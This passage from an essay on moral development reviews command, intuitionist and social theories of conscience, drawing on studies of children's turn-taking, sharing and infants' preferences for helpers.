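# How Moral Sense Develops Through Social Interaction, and Whether Values Can Be Learned from Social Practice

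## What is a moral sense, and what needs explaining?

A moral sense is the capacity to judge actions right or wrong and to be moved by that judgment. (Some eighteenth-century philosophers used the phrase more narrowly, for an inner sense that perceives virtue.) Infants hit and bite their caregivers. Dahl and Srinivasan report in *Moral Development* (2026), a short survey of the field, that by about age three children judge hitting wrong, show guilt and try to share fairly. One line of thinkers, from Rousseau to present-day psychologists, holds that living with other people produces this change, and that people grow morally by reconciling what they want with a standard their group shares. Others trace morality to the commands of an authority, or to truths that people grasp directly.

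A girl is learning to wait her turn at a playground slide. At first she waits because her father tells her to, and when he looks away she pushes ahead. Later she waits even when no adult is around. Later still, she objects when she sees a boy push in front of another child, although her own place in line is safe.

Psychologists have studied each of these steps, and each is harder to interpret than it looks. Even a child who waits while a parent watches may be complying in either of two ways. Kochanska and Aksan (2006), in *Children's Conscience and Self-Regulation*, distinguish compliance that lasts only as long as the parent keeps up the pressure from willing, eager compliance. They found that children who showed more of the willing kind also kept rules better when nobody was supervising them.

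*Chimpanzees monopolize and children take turns in a limited resource problem* (Knofe, Engelmann and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that bears on the second step and resembles the slide example. The experimenter gave pairs of five-year-olds two ink stamps joined by a rope so short that only one child could use a stamp at a time, then left the room. The children took turns and ended up roughly even, whereas in a matching set-up with chimpanzees, one animal typically took about three quarters of the turns. But each child's partner was in the room and could pull back, which is a reason to share that has little to do with fairness.

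The third step matters so much because a child who protests when someone pushes in front of her may simply be angry. Vaish, Missana and Tomasello (2011) therefore call intervention on behalf of a third party "the real test case for moral understanding". The test is good but imperfect. Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015) point out that in a well-known procedure where a puppet breaks the rules of a game, a child who protests may only be reacting to disobedience towards an authority. Silence is just as hard to interpret. *Neural computations in children's third-party interventions* reports that 16 of 46 children aged three to six openly protested when an adult in the experiment did wrong; of the 30 who kept quiet, 17 looked uneasy or angry.

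The girl is defending a norm, a standard by which members of a group judge conduct. *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms* (Schmidt and Rakoczy, 2023) lists four features of norms, and turn-taking at the slide has all four. It sets a standard of correctness, so pushing in counts as a mistake and not just as something unusual. It has force, in that it gives her a reason to wait, though she is still able to do otherwise. It applies generally, to anyone who joins the line, including her. And it holds relative to a context, since players in a football match don't take turns with the ball.

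Waiting in line for the slide is also a social practice, that is, a recurring joint activity whose participants treat some ways of acting as correct and others as mistaken. Adults appeal to such practices without spelling them out. *Moral landscapes and morally meaningful encounters*, a sociological study of rudeness between strangers, describes a young man who confronts a queue-jumper at a crowded bar and tells him that waiting in line is "just common sense". The young man had lost his own place, but he appealed to a rule he assumed they both knew. Some parts of the practice are mere convention, such as which side of the ladder the line forms on. But the rule that everyone should get a turn is about fairness, which most definitions of morality include.

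The girl may be following the norm out of heteronomy, which is following rules because someone else imposes them, or autonomy, which is following rules one accepts as one's own. In *Young children enforce social norms*, Marco Schmidt and Michael Tomasello describe this change in how children treat the rules of games. At some point children stop treating the rules as dictates from powerful authorities and begin to treat them as something like agreements they have entered into. The girl may not yet be autonomous on the first day she waits alone, because she may still be obeying her father, having learned to imagine him watching.

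### Three families of theory

According to a command theory, the girl ought to wait because an authority such as God, the state or her parents requires it. In some versions the authority is inside her, and her conscience is her father's order, which she has taken in and now gives to herself.

Intuitionism is the view that we know some moral truths without inferring them from other truths. An intuitionist would say that the girl has come to see that pushing in is wrong, and that she needs no further premise to know it. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in his *Methods of Ethics*, described intuitionists as claiming "the power of seeing clearly that certain kinds of actions are right".

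On a social account, the girl formed her moral sense by dealing with other people. She played and quarrelled with other children, who objected when she pushed in, and in time she learned to see her own conduct as anyone else in the line would.

These families overlap more than their partisans tend to admit. A believer in divine commands can accept that children learn the commands from their parents. A psychologist who thinks conscience is a parent's internalized voice holds both a command theory and a social account. Social accounts also differ among themselves. Dahl and Srinivasan distinguish socialization theories, on which parents and others lead children to adopt the values of their culture, from constructivist theories, on which children form their own moral views as they try to make sense of their interactions with others. Both are social accounts in the sense used here, but they make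 rather different predictions about children.

Any of these theories has to explain why people everywhere have a moral sense, yet moral views vary between individuals, societies and generations. Dahl and Srinivasan call this one of the great puzzles of human nature. A theory that explains only what people share can't easily explain the variety. If children absorb whatever surrounds them, it is also hard to explain why they sometimes reject what their elders taught them. For example, the girl at the slide may one day decide, without being told, that a strict line is unfair to a boy on crutches. Dahl and Srinivasan note that socialization theorists have not usually tried to explain such dissent, and neither have nativists, who hold that evolution built a moral sense into human beings.

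### Three questions about one child

Part of the reason why the theories seem to talk past each other is that people run together three questions about the girl.

How did she come by her moral sense? That is a factual question, for psychology and history.

Is she really obligated to wait, and if so, why? Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher, called this "the normative question" in her 1992 Tanner Lectures, *The Sources of Normativity*. She began with Hugo Grotius, who claimed in 1625 that human beings would have obligations even if there were no God. Thomas Hobbes and Samuel Pufendorf replied that moral conduct, however useful to society, is not really obligatory unless a sovereign commands it. Hobbes could have accepted every finding about how children learn, including those about five-year-olds and ink stamps, and still denied that the findings showed anyone to be under an obligation.

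Another question is whether someone who only watched the children, such as an anthropologist, a newcomer to the playground or a machine, could work out what they value. This differs from asking how the girl learned, because she took part, and she minded when other children shouted at her for getting it wrong. It also differs from asking what binds her, because an observer can understand a code without accepting it. A historian can learn which insults called for a challenge under the code of duelling and still think the code was mad.

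### Why origins do not settle authority

The most common way of confusing the first two questions is the genetic fallacy, which treats an account of where a belief came from as if it showed whether the belief is justified or true. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, explains that this is usually a mistake because whether a belief is true depends on its content. If the cat is on the mat, the belief that it is there is true, whether good eyesight or a blow to the head produced it. Similarly, if the girl's father taught her to take turns only because he wanted a quiet afternoon, his motive explains why she believes pushing in is unfair but doesn't show whether it is.

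People can commit the fallacy when defending the moral faculty as well as when discrediting it. Sidgwick observed that intuitionists and their opponents both assumed that people had reason to distrust the moral faculty if it developed out of something else, and that they could rely on it if it was original to the human mind. Either assumption, he wrote in the *Methods of Ethics*, "appears to me devoid of foundation". He gave two reasons in an 1876 essay, *The Theory of Evolution in its Application to Practice*. First, all the moral principles that people have held, including those that contradict each other, must have developed from something, so the fact that a principle developed cannot show whether it is true. Second, if development were a ground for distrust, it would count equally against every other human faculty, including those needed to make the argument.

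The origin of a belief can still be relevant to whether it is true. Klement argues that if a reliable process produced a belief, this is good evidence that the belief is true. An unreliable source is much weaker evidence that a belief is false. A belief taken from a fortune-telling toy may well be unjustified, but the toy answers yes-or-no questions correctly about half the time, so the source does not show that the belief is false. The philosopher Maarten Boudry goes further in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021). He argues that when a person has no independent justification for a belief, knowing how it arose often helps a good deal in judging how credible it is. Someone who has the proof that there is no largest prime number can ignore how he first came to believe it. But few people go on believing in the spirits of the Ouija board once they learn that the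 participants unconsciously push the glass with small hand movements.

Boudry's main target is religious belief, and it is not obvious which side of his distinction morality falls on. An intuitionist will say that the wrongness of pushing in is evident to anyone who thinks about it, so the girl's upbringing is irrelevant. A sceptic will answer that it seems evident only because of her upbringing. Appealing to reliability does not easily settle the dispute either. One can check a person's eyesight by walking over to the mat, but one can check whether an upbringing produces true moral beliefs only if one already has some idea which moral beliefs are true.

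So a complete history of the girl's moral sense would settle the question of authority only with a further premise. Some defenders of social accounts offer the premise that a norm binds people because they have jointly accepted it. On that view, the history matters a good deal. But the premise needs a philosophical argument, because no study of children could establish it.

### Knowing a value and holding it

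An observer can know what a group values without holding those values. Knowing a group's values means being able to say or predict what its members count as right, while holding them means giving them weight in deciding what to do, including when that requires giving something up. Joan Grusec and Jacqueline Goodnow built this distinction into their model of parental discipline in *Impact of Parental Discipline Methods on the Child's Internalization of Values* (1994). In their model, a child must first perceive the parent's message accurately and then accept or reject it. In a commentary, *Beyond Cognition* (1994), Grazyna Kochanska thought the model best suited to middle childhood and adolescence, and pointed to emotional reactions and other processes at work in younger children.

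Children can endorse a norm of sharing several years before they follow it. Smith, Blake and Harris (2013), in *I Should but I Won't*, gave children at a Boston museum four scented stickers each. They let some children share with another child who would visit later, and asked others how many stickers they ought to share. Among three- and four-year-olds, those who could share gave away 0.50 stickers on average, while those asked what they ought to give said 1.76, close to half. The gap had nearly closed among seven- and eight-year-olds, who gave 1.71 on average and said they ought to give 2.00.

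Scores on two tests of self-control did not account for the change with age, which suggests that weak willpower does not explain the younger children's behavior. When Smith and colleagues asked a further group of three- and four-year-olds to predict what they would give, the average was 0.94. These children knew the norm and apparently had no plan to follow it. Smith and colleagues conclude that, when sharing means giving something up, the norm influences children more as they get older. The samples are small (only eleven of the youngest children made a real choice), and the children who said what they ought to give were not the ones whose giving was measured. The results are therefore better evidence that a gap exists than of its exact size.

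This also complicates the order of events at the slide. The girl gives up very little when she objects to a boy who pushes in, but she loses a turn when she waits, so she could well start correcting other children before she reliably waits herself. An observer who learned to state every rule of the playground would have got only as far as those three-year-olds, which is some way short of having a moral sense.

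### How the questions hang together

If conscience is only obedience, or if people are born knowing right from wrong, then the girl's dealings with other children merely bring out something that comes from elsewhere. Anyone defending a social account therefore has to answer these two views first. They must then explain how a private wish can come to agree with what Rousseau called the general will, the will directed at a group's common good, and how a child takes up a standard common to everyone. It also matters whether she gets that standard from adults with authority over her or, as the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget came to stress, from playmates who are her equals. Studies of children can test much of this.

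What an onlooker can learn depends partly on how the child learns. If protest and correction teach the child, then an onlooker, human or machine, who records only who went down the slide and when is missing most of the evidence. A learner who did take every value from a practice would seem to have no basis for criticizing it. Whether anyone can learn that a practice is wrong also bears on whether values learned from a practice hold only for the people who share it.

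## Is conscience obedience to commands?

A command theory may explain what makes waiting in line obligatory, or where the girl's conscience comes from. Either explanation could be true without the other. Sigmund Freud, for example, traced conscience to the authority of parents, but he did not think this origin made morality binding.

### Commands as the source of obligation

Divine command theory is the view that acts are obligatory because God commands them. Robert Adams (1987), in *Divine Commands and the Social Nature of Obligation*, defended it with an argument that starts from ordinary human relationships. In premises, it runs roughly as follows:

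1. To be obliged to do something is to be under a demand that some person or group actually makes.
2. People have some moral obligations that no human community demands of them, and some things that communities do demand are not morally binding.
3. So the demands that make up moral obligation must come from someone better than any human community.
4. Only a loving God fits that description.
5. So to be morally obliged is to be under a demand from a loving God.

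An atheist could accept most of this and conclude that nobody has any moral obligations.

Adams uses guilt to show that obligation involves a demand. If a man wrongs a friend and the two fall out, his guilt ends when the friend forgives him. If he learns instead that the estrangement has done the friend good, his guilt eases but does not go away. Adams infers that guilt is largely alienation from someone who expected better. He then uses the case of Adolf Eichmann to show that human demands are not enough to create a moral obligation. Eichmann had in one sense a duty to arrange the transport of Jews to extermination camps, since his superiors required it and would have been angry if he had failed, but he had no moral duty to do it.

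So this command theory is a social theory of obligation, with God as the most important member of the society. The step most open to challenge is therefore the one from "no human community" to "only God." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theological Voluntarism* (2002) reports the philosopher Erik Wielenberg's objection that other human beings can also have the standing to hold a wrongdoer to account. Standing is an entitlement, so God's greater power and knowledge do not show that God alone has it. Adams would presumably answer that only actual demands create obligations, and that humanity as a whole has never demanded anything.

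### The Euthyphro objection

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. The same question arises about commands. If God commands kindness because it is already obligatory, the command does not create the obligation. If kindness is obligatory only because God commands it, God seems to have had no reason to prefer it to cruelty, and could have made cruelty a duty. Calling God good would also mean little more than that God meets God's own standards.

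Adams replied with a narrower theory. In *Divine Command Metaethics Modified Again* (1979), he proposed that wrongness is the property of being contrary to the commands of a loving God. He meant this as a discovery about what wrongness is, much as chemists discovered that water is H2O, and not as a definition of the word "wrong", which believers and atheists use in the same sense. The theory covers only obligation and related properties, such as right and wrong. It does not cover goodness or love, so God can have reasons for commanding kindness that do not depend on any command. According to *Adams on the nature of obligation* (2009), the advantage of specifying a loving God is that wanton cruelty can no longer turn out to be obligatory.

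Some critics still object that the theory implies torture would be obligatory if God commanded it. They find this unacceptable even if God could never issue the command.

Adams also cannot easily remove all the arbitrariness from his view. He thinks a loving God could have commanded different principles about euthanasia from the ones he believes are in force. If love settled every question, one could say that people ought to do whatever a loving God *would* command, and it would no longer matter whether God exists or has commanded anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the remaining arbitrariness as tolerable because people's obligations already depend partly on chance. That is easier to accept about who owes whom a favour than about euthanasia.

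### What obliges anyone to obey?

The regress objection goes back to Ralph Cudworth, a seventeenth-century English philosopher. If a stranger orders someone to fetch his slippers, no duty results. God's orders must therefore have an authority that the stranger's lack, and this authority seems to consist in the fact that people ought to obey God. But that is itself an obligation, so on the theory God must have created it by a command. Such a command would bind only people who already had a duty to obey God, so it could not create that duty. Cudworth concluded that the "obligation to obey all positive laws is older than all laws".

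Mark Schroeder (2005), in *Cudworth and Normative Explanations*, argues that this relies on an ambiguity. "People ought to do what God commands" may mean only that *if* God commands something, people ought to do it. Or it may mean that they already have an obligation to obey. The conditional claim is enough to distinguish God from the stranger. It gives nobody an obligation until God commands something, so a theory of where obligations come from does not have to explain it.

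To get from the conditional claim to a prior duty, Cudworth must also assume that whenever a fact makes it true that a person ought to do something, this is because doing it is a way of doing something else she ought to do anyway. Some explanations work like this. In one of Schroeder's examples, a poetry student has to write every morning about whatever she is thinking about, so on the day she is thinking about Phil's smile, she ought to write about that. But most explanations outside ethics do not work this way. Marcus is north of Chicago because he is in Milwaukee, and this explanation does not require another place that he was already north of.

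Schroeder shows that the regress objection to divine commands, if it worked, would also rule out any other theory that derives all obligations from one source, including theories based on self-interest or hypothetical contracts. The objection would also apply to a social account on which norms bind people because they have jointly accepted them, since one could ask why anyone ought to stick to what they have accepted.

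Other replies try to explain why God's commands have authority. According to Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, "Summary" (Final Chapter)*, the philosopher John Hare holds that anyone who understands the word "God" can see that God is to be loved, and that loving God means obeying God. This stops the regress, but it relies on a truth that people know directly, which is the kind of truth intuitionists believe in. Adams appeals instead to believers' relationship with God. People who value belonging to a community have a reason to meet its reasonable demands as an expression of that belonging. Believers who value their relationship with God have a similar reason to obey God, which doesn't depend on any earlier duty to do so.

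Adams also concedes that nobody can issue a command unless a practice of commanding and obeying already exists, along with obligation in the thin sense in which Eichmann had a duty. So even on his theory, God's commands presuppose a social practice that they did not create.

### Conscience as authority taken inside

The Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain would have said that the girl at the slide got her conscience from being governed. In *The Emotions and the Will* (second edition, 1865), he took conscience to be an inner imitation of outer government. On his account, a child obeys at first because disobedience brings pain, and soon dreads the forbidden act itself. Affection for the parent adds a fear of hurting someone the child loves. Once old enough to see what a rule is for, the child also obeys out of approval for its purpose. In *Conscience Is Learned*, a selection from his *Moral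 Science*, Bain adds that people come to feel revulsion at wrongdoing and resentment towards wrongdoers, and that remorse is the same feelings turned on oneself. He thought nothing in these feelings was inborn, except where they coincide with self-interest or sympathy.

The psychologist Solomon Asch, in a passage that Lander University's *Topics Worth Investigating* quotes, objected to equating the sense of obligation with the fear of punishment. People can feel they have done wrong when they expect no punishment, and can expect punishment when they feel they have done nothing wrong. Bain has a fair answer to the first case, because a dread that punishment created could outlast the punishments. He has more trouble explaining the second, such as when a driver who has had plenty of education under authority expects a parking fine but feels no remorse.

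Freud's account, which Velleman (1999) reconstructs from across Freud's works in *A Rational Superego*, is more elaborate. A small child fears losing the parents' love, and with it their protection, but also loves and admires them. In what Freud called the Oedipus complex, the child's love becomes an attachment that the child has to give up, and the child copes by internalizing the parents as imagined figures. This internal parent is the superego. It watches, criticizes and threatens to punish the rest of the personality, and Freud identified the sense of guilt with fear of it. But the superego is also an ideal that the child tries to live up to.

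David Velleman, an American philosopher, argues that the threats alone could not produce guilt. A child constantly teased as stupid may internalize the teasing and blush at the mere thought of speaking in class. He still feels embarrassment, because internalizing the teasing does not create a new emotion. By the same reasoning, a threat from an internal parent should produce the ordinary fear people feel towards a bully. On Velleman's reading, admiration turns this fear into guilt, because the child accepts the standard behind the criticism and so regards the aggression as punishment.

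Freud then needs to explain the admiration, and Velleman thinks he fails. One of Freud's explanations is that the infant wants to be like his father because he wants to swallow him, at an age when love and hunger are not yet distinct. But wanting something in this way does not make it a standard for judging oneself. A boy who is still hungry after dinner is disappointed with the meal, but he has no reason to be disappointed in himself.

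Freud also describes older children comparing their parents with other adults and deciding that their parents fall short. They could not do this if their only standards were copies of their parents. Velleman concludes that children can judge what deserves admiration, a capacity Freud said little about, and he uses it to revise Freud's theory. He argues that children respond to loving parents' ability to put another person's needs before their own wishes or, in Kant's terms, to treat a person as an end. A child who internalizes this has a standard by which she can criticize her family's rules and even her parents.

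Velleman admits that this goes well beyond what Freud wrote, and that young children will have only an approximation of it. It also gives up much of the original claim, since conscience isn't simply obedience if the inner voice has moral authority only because the child judges it worth listening to.

### Does discipline produce conscience?

The American psychologist Martin Hoffman distinguished power assertion, in which parents rely on threats and force, from induction, in which they explain how the child's act affected someone else. In a 1967 study of American seventh-graders, he and Herbert Saltzstein found that middle-class children tended to show more guilt and other signs of an internal conscience if their mothers used induction, and fewer if their mothers used power assertion. They found few such links among lower-class children. The middle-class results are the opposite of what one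 would expect if conscience were just an internalized fear of punishment. But they are correlations, so they may partly reflect how much easier it is to reason with a child who already cares about other people.

Grazyna Kochanska's finding that children who comply willingly also follow rules better when unsupervised suggests the same. But a meta-analysis, *Parenting behaviors that shape child compliance*, notes that it can be hard to judge which kind of compliance a child is showing. It also describes some refusal as a normal part of developing autonomy, which fits poorly with the idea that developing a conscience means becoming more obedient.

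Questionnaires do not remove the difficulty. *Kindergarten children's attachment security, inhibitory control, and the internalization of rules* uses one that Kochanska and colleagues developed, in which mothers rate from 1 to 7 whether their children keep rules when alone, admit wrongdoing, make amends and are bothered when others break rules. The answers on each scale are reasonably consistent (Cronbach's alpha was between 0.72 and 0.87, where 1 is the maximum). But they are mothers' reports, and they do not show why a child keeps a rule when alone.

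*Adultcentrism in the moral instruction of Di Zi Gui*, a paper on a traditional Chinese text of moral instruction for children, draws on self-determination theory, a psychological theory of motivation, to distinguish three motives: avoiding punishment, avoiding feeling guilty or unworthy, and understanding the point of the action. Freud's superego, in its purely threatening form, fits the second motive because it works through fear of guilt. Rating how well a child behaves when alone would not show whether the child acts from this fear or from understanding.

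Infants' responses when their mothers tell them to stop provide more direct evidence. According to *Mothers' Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions*, infants complied at once in 59 percent of situations in which they were harming someone, compared with 42 percent when the danger was to themselves and 46 percent when the problem was practical, such as a mess. The mother was the authority in every case, so her authority alone can't account for the difference. She may have sounded more serious about hitting than about spilled food. The gap remained when the analysis excluded every situation in which the mother physically intervened, so physical restraint does not explain it.

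Taken together, this is decent evidence against the view that conscience is only fear of punishment. It is much weaker evidence against Bain, who allowed for affection and understanding, or against a version of Freud in which admiration explains much of conscience.

### Which command theories are rigid?

Critics often call command theories rigid. Here, "rigid" means that someone fixes the content of morality before the people who must follow it have any say. Rules that change or allow exceptions can still be rigid in this sense. For example, a sovereign who rewrote the law every morning would be imposing a rigid morality if his subjects had no part in the rewriting. A line in the *Di Zi Gui* illustrates this attitude by instructing children to accept their parents' admonitions compliantly.

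The simple form of divine command theory is rigid, and so is Hobbes's view if the sovereign's word alone determines what is obligatory. Making God a legislator who issues general rules instead of a commander who gives orders, an alternative the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, would not help. God might then be bound by the rules too, but human beings would still have had no part in making them.

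The charge that conscience becomes obedience to commands applies only partly to Adams's view. He thinks God upholds many of the obligations that human institutions define, so those institutions have already shaped much of what God requires. He also cites Abraham, who appealed to justice when he argued with God about the fate of Sodom. But the charge still applies where God's choice alone settles the matter, as it may with euthanasia.

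Among the psychological theories, Freud's is the most open to the charge that it reduces conscience to obedience. He held that the earliest images of the parents fix the superego, and that the people a child later comes to admire affect only the rest of the personality. The charge applies less to Bain's theory, since a child who comes to understand a rule's purpose can presumably notice when the rule fails to serve it. It does not apply to Velleman's revised superego, because the child can use the internalized standard to challenge any particular demand. But this is only because Velleman credits the child with an ability to recognize what is worth admiring, and he does not explain where that ability comes from.

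## Is the moral sense inborn or intuitive?

Velleman's child can recognize which adults are worth admiring. She uses this ability to judge her own parents, so it is hard to see how they could have given her all of it. Three well-known claims about such abilities are often called "intuition". The eighteenth-century philosopher Francis Hutcheson held that people perceive virtue by an inner sense, much as they perceive beauty. Richard Price, Sidgwick and W. D. Ross held that some moral principles are self-evident to reason. The legal scholar and cognitive scientist John Mikhail holds that people are born with unconscious rules for judging actions.

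Only Mikhail claims that moral rules are inborn. Hutcheson thought the inner sense was natural but denied that it came with any innate ideas, and Ross said that moral principles are not evident from the beginning of our lives.

### Hutcheson's inner sense

Hutcheson disagreed with writers who traced moral approval to self-interest, arguing that we do not approve of people simply because they benefit us. In his *Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* (1725), he imagined two men who do us the same service, one out of goodwill and the other because someone forces him to. We benefit equally from both but feel quite differently about them. We also despise a traitor who betrays his country to ours, even when we profit from the betrayal.

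In a later work, the *Illustrations on the Moral Sense* (1728), Hutcheson argued that reason could not be the source of approval either. A woman can work out by reason that an act will make other people happier, but she will approve of it only if she already approves of making people happier. Hutcheson concluded that human beings have a moral sense, in the narrow eighteenth-century meaning of the phrase, which makes them feel a distinctive pleasure when they observe benevolence.

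These are good arguments against the self-interest theory, but they don't show that the moral sense is inborn. Someone could acquire a taste for goodwill from her upbringing and then feel it as immediately as Hutcheson describes. Adam Smith, Hutcheson's student, explained approval without a special sense, through sympathy and the imagined view of an impartial spectator.

Price raises a deeper objection in *A Review of the Principal Questions in Morals* (1758), similar to the Euthyphro objection to divine commands. God could have given us a sense that took pleasure in cruelty, and cruelty would then have been virtuous. Hutcheson had already accepted that God could have given us such a sense, but thought a benevolent God would choose one that approves of benevolence. He also held that we cannot call the moral sense itself good or evil, any more than we can call the sense of taste sweet or bitter.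 But if the sense cannot be judged, it is unclear why God's choice was good and not just one that people with this sense happen to like.

### Self-evident principles

Price himself thought that the understanding grasps right and wrong directly, as it grasps mathematical truths. The main argument is that justification has to stop somewhere. If the girl at the slide says that pushing in is wrong because it is unfair, someone can ask what is wrong with unfairness, and eventually she will run out of reasons. Sidgwick made this argument to his fellow utilitarians, who think that right acts are those that produce the most happiness. They often presented themselves as opponents of intuition, but they needed the premise that people ought to promote the general happiness, and could not derive it from facts about what people want.

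An intuitionist can accept nearly everything a social account says about how children develop. Ross held that moral principles, like mathematical axioms, are evident without proof, but only to someone who is mature enough and has given them enough attention. A child may need years of playground quarrels before she can see that pushing into a queue is wrong, just as she needs to learn to count before she can see that two and two make four. The two views can conflict only over what justifies her belief.

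The most serious objection is that thoughtful people disagree about what is self-evident, and Sidgwick took it seriously. In the *Methods of Ethics* he required a self-evident principle to be clear, to survive careful reflection, to be consistent with other such principles and to be accepted by competent judges. If someone else denies what I find evident, and I have no more reason to think he is mistaken than that I am, I can't remain certain.

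Ross set out a theory of prima facie duties in *The Right and the Good* (1930). A prima facie duty is a consideration that counts in favour of an act but can be outweighed by others. His list includes keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, showing gratitude and not injuring others. If a man who has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose comes across the victims of an accident, his promise still counts, but he should stop and help. Ross thought it self-evident that each of these considerations counts, but he thought our judgement of what to do all things considered is never more than probable opinion. Two people can therefore disagree about whether to lie to a murderer looking for his victim, and still agree that lying counts against an act and that saving a life counts in favour of it.

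This explains a lot of moral disagreement, including the girl's own doubts when a boy on crutches joins the line. It doesn't explain all of it, because people also disagree about what belongs on the list. A utilitarian thinks that promises matter only because keeping them does good. Ross asked such a person to imagine that keeping a promise to one man would produce 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for another man. Most people would not find it obvious that one ought to break the promise. But a determined utilitarian will say that he does find it obvious, and he may be just as thoughtful as Ross. By Sidgwick's test, neither is entitled to certainty about promises if they disagree in this way.

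### Moral grammar

Mikhail's theory, which he set out most fully in *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011), describes how minds work and does not depend on whether any moral principle is true. He models it on Noam Chomsky's linguistics. English speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks, and Chomsky inferred that they know the rule unconsciously.

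Most people agree about some moral cases. In one case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander switches it to a side track, where it will kill one. In another, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. In a large online study that Marc Hauser, Mikhail and colleagues published in 2007, about nine in ten respondents thought it permissible to switch the trolley in a case like the first, but about one in ten thought it permissible to push the man. Few who judged both cases could give an adequate reason for treating them differently.

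On Mikhail's account, the mind reaches these verdicts in steps. It puts the events in order, works out what caused what, identifies the good and bad effects, and separates those the agent intended from side effects. It then applies rules to the result. One rule forbids intentional battery, which covers pushing the man. Another, a version of the principle of double effect, permits some acts that cause harm as a side effect of a greater good.

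The argument that such rules are inborn is called the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Children come to judge new cases by a particular rule, such as one that treats intended harm as worse than harm that is merely foreseen. Nobody teaches them this rule, and most adults could not state it. The praise and scolding children receive would fit many other, incompatible rules equally well, a problem called underdetermination. Since children still settle on roughly the same rule, something other than their evidence must lead them to it, and Mikhail concludes that it is inborn. He can also point to early judgments that do not just repeat what adults say. Dahl and Srinivasan report that three- and four-year-olds typically say hitting would be wrong even in a place with no rule against it, and even if adults had given permission.

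The obvious objection to the argument is that children's evidence may not be poor. Dahl and Srinivasan note that infants help and hit others increasingly often around their first birthday, and that their families respond with strong encouragement and disapproval. This gives a child thousands of lessons before she can say much, and some researchers argue that ordinary statistical learning could extract the rules from them.

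Mikhail's side can reply that a scolded child learns that she did something wrong, but not what made it wrong. When a boy knocks his sister over, his mother's anger fits a rule against harming people on purpose, but also a rule against running indoors or making sisters cry. To pick out the right feature, he must already be inclined to sort acts by intention. This is a fair point, but the inclination could be part of a general ability to understand others, since children need to track intentions to make sense of almost anything people do, including talking. The argument supports a specifically *moral* grammar only if such general abilities, together with the feedback children receive, would not lead them to the same rules.

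### Haidt's social intuitionist model

The American psychologist Jonathan Haidt uses "intuition" in yet another sense. For him it is a moral judgment, with a feeling of approval or disapproval, that appears in the mind suddenly and without any awareness of having reasoned. Such a judgment may be quite mistaken. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), he described six links between intuition, judgment and reasoning, which can be illustrated by the girl and a friend who both see a boy push in:

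1. *Intuitive judgment.* The girl sees the boy push in and at once feels that he has done wrong.
2. *Post hoc reasoning.* She looks for reasons afterwards to support what she already thinks.
3. *Reasoned persuasion.* She gives her reasons to her friend. If they work, they do so mainly by triggering a new intuition in him.
4. *Social persuasion.* Her friend sees that she is indignant and begins to feel the same, although she has given him no reasons.
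5. *Reasoned judgment.* Someone reasons her way to a conclusion and holds to it against her first intuition. Haidt thinks this is rare.
6. *Private reflection.* She imagines how things look to the boy, and this produces a second intuition that competes with the first.

Haidt's best-known evidence comes from interviews about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, using contraception, and are not harmed. Many people condemned them, gave reasons that the story had already ruled out, and went on condemning them when they had no reasons left. He called this "moral dumbfounding". Edward Royzman and colleagues objected in 2015 that many participants did not believe the act would be harmless, and so had a reason to condemn it. This weakens the evidence that reasoning only comes after the judgment. Dahl and Srinivasan observe that researchers who study children and adolescents have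 mostly given reasoning a central role, whereas leading scholars of infancy and of adulthood treat it as peripheral.

But the third and fourth links, in which one person's words or visible reactions change what another person finds intuitively wrong, do not depend on the dumbfounding studies. Haidt also thought that intuitions develop socially. He compared them with speech sounds, since babies can at first distinguish sounds from many languages and later lose some of the distinctions that the language around them doesn't use. Similarly, he suggested, children start with a wide range of possible moral intuitions, and their culture's customs and their peers strengthen some of these while others fade. A judgment that is intuitive in Haidt's sense can therefore develop from something inborn and still be shaped by other people. We can infer very little about where the girl's objection came from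 just because she objects instantly, without thinking.

### What babies prefer

Testing babies is a more direct way to look for an inborn contribution. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), the psychologists Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a character that tried and failed to climb a hill. A "helper" pushed it up, and a "hinderer" pushed it back down. After the infants watched these scenes repeatedly, an experimenter offered them the helper and the hinderer. Fourteen of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.

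Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, proposed the simpler explanation that infants might just like whichever character they associated with the climber's bouncing at the top of the hill. When they changed where the climber bounced, the infants' choices shifted. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied by comparing the bouncing with a social cue, the climber's gaze towards the top of the hill, and concluded that the gaze drove the preference for helpers. She suggested that without it, infants may not have understood what the climber was trying to do.

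A much larger test followed as part of ManyBabies, a collaboration in which many laboratories run the same infant study. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2025), in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories on five continents. The final sample included 567 of them, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. Of those who saw the social version of the hill scene, 49.34 percent preferred the helper, about what random choice would produce. Hamlin was one of the researchers.

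In the blog post *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024), a member of the team considers two main explanations. The first is that the original result and its successful replications may have been false positives or reflected some confound. The second is that infants may have the preference but these videos failed to bring it out, perhaps because they moved too fast. All 37 laboratories used the same standardized displays, so the large number of infants does not rule out a problem with the displays. The team member thinks this second explanation, poor implementation or measurement, is less likely, and doesn't find it very comforting either, since it would mean that a roomful of experts could not design a procedure that reliably produces the effect.

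Other evidence does not settle the choice between these explanations. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, had detailed advice from Hamlin on their procedure, and 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper. By contrast, *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, a meta-analysis of 181 results from 4,036 infants and toddlers, estimates the overall preference for kind or fair characters at 64 percent, with a confidence interval from 61 to 68. The meta-analysis found no sign of publication bias, but studies with larger samples reported smaller effects, so 64 percent may be too high. Results also differed between live shows and films.

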